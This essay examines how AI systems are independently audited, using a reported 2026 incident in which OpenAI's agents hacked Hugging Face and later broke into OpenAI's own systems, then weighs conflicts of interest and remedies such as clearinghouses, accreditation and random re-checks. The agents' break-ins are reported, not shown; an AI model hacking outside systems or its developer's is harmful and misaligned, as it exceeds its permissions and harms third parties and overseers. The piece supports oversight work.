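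In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done and why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

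METR needed AI to analyze about 1,300 records of agents' activity, most of them extremely long. METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, but OpenAI controlled how much analysis the investigators could do, including how fast their AI assistants could work, though it raised that limit when they asked. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model doing the analysis belonged to the same family as one in the attack. METR noticed no lies from its assistants but could not rule them out.

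OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked to add one of them, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That is a fair question, but the answer could help OpenAI by shifting some of the blame to the test's designers.

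OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI was generous in some ways. It invited the investigators back twice after a planned two-day visit, and it increased the records from about 285 to 1,300 after they pointed out gaps.

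METR took no fee, but it still had a reason to be tactful. It acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. METR still stood by its conclusions. An investigator paid from a central fund would feel the same pressure if companies could refuse it access.

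On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to any information. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR. Such a body could set its own dates and wouldn't need to worry about being invited back.

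### Personal and intellectual ties

METR depends on donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. It also says it can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes, of METR, had previously written that it was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", partly because several companies gave it free access to their models for general research. A company could withdraw that access after an unwelcome report.

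Critics also object to evaluators' personal connections. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR.

Another complaint is that some evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. An evaluator who expects disaster may see an ambiguous result as a warning, while one with friends at the developer may give it the benefit of the doubt. One person can have both biases, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

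AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit. That is a good reason to allow some ties between assessors and AI companies, but those ties can still do harm. METR has contradicted companies it works with, as when it judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said it hadn't. Its stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure is easy, but readers still have to guess how much a marriage or former job affected the findings. Assigning an assessor without such ties avoids this problem, if one with the right skills is available. A larger pool of experts would make this easier, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

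### Comparing the remedies

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit and oversee auditing firms, fund audits with industry fees, and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could then no longer hire the firm most likely to approve its model. One AAL-2 audit a year for each of the six companies in the White House accord would cost at least $6 million in total before administration, based on Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate of $1 million per audit.

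The main weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary. A developer that could leave after a bad report would have the same kind of power over the clearinghouse as a client has over an auditor. Requiring companies to join for several years would help, but only a law could bring in those that don't want to join. Political influence is another risk, since one body would assign every auditor. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and gives this as a reason for agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing the technical work themselves.

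Public accreditation is less ambitious. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) describes a House bill that would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, and the department could withdraw it from dishonest ones. But in the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had certified every auditor and could strike them off, and false reports were still common until the payments and re-checks changed. California's registry will have the same limitation, because the audited companies will still choose and pay their auditors.

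Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, licensed assessors would report to CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, at least twice a year, according to a Washington Examiner article, so a developer couldn't keep a bad result to itself. The article argues for licensing private assessors instead of paying CAISI to do all the testing, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Several competing groups may well invent better tests than one agency would, but they would also compete for clients unless someone else assigned the work.

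The UK concentrated on the assessors' skills. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but found that third-party specialists made up a relatively small part of it. The department wanted to build a profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills, and later moving towards professional certification. An assessor could cite the code when refusing to soften a finding. This might help a little, but Boeing's representatives already had a formal duty to the FAA, and many still felt pressure from their employer. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, and its successor may have other plans.

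The Center for Democracy and Technology has proposed eight conditions for getting outside assessment right. It warns that a badly designed system might do more to protect AI companies than people. For instance, a company might use a narrow audit to defend itself against criticism of something the auditor never examined. For such conditions to work, legislators and scheme owners have to adopt them, and someone has to check that assessors comply.

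| Remedy | What it could fix | What it would cost or leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Companies choosing and paying their own auditors | A new federal body; companies could stay out |
| Public accreditation | Incompetent assessors, and dishonest ones if someone catches them | Expert public staff; companies may still choose and pay |
| A profession of assessors (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) | Shortages of skill; the lack of a shared code | Years of training; clients still pay |
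| Eight conditions (Center for Democracy and Technology) | Schemes that are too narrow or protect companies more than people | Little money, but others have to adopt and enforce them |
| A public body that can compel evidence | Investigations that need the company's consent | A new law and expert staff |
| Random re-checks | False or careless test results | About $1,500 for each short test of the bank's agent; much harder for judgements |

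Re-checks also need people with no stake in the result. The Gujarat experiment used colleges whose rules barred them from auditing these plants, so they had no clients there to please. AIUC couldn't do the re-checks in its own scheme, because it already runs the tests. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, according to Curi, though some people doubt that such fierce competitors would agree. Rivals have the skills and would look hard for faults, but each would gain from exaggerating them. A developer would also be reluctant to show its best model to the company most likely to copy it.
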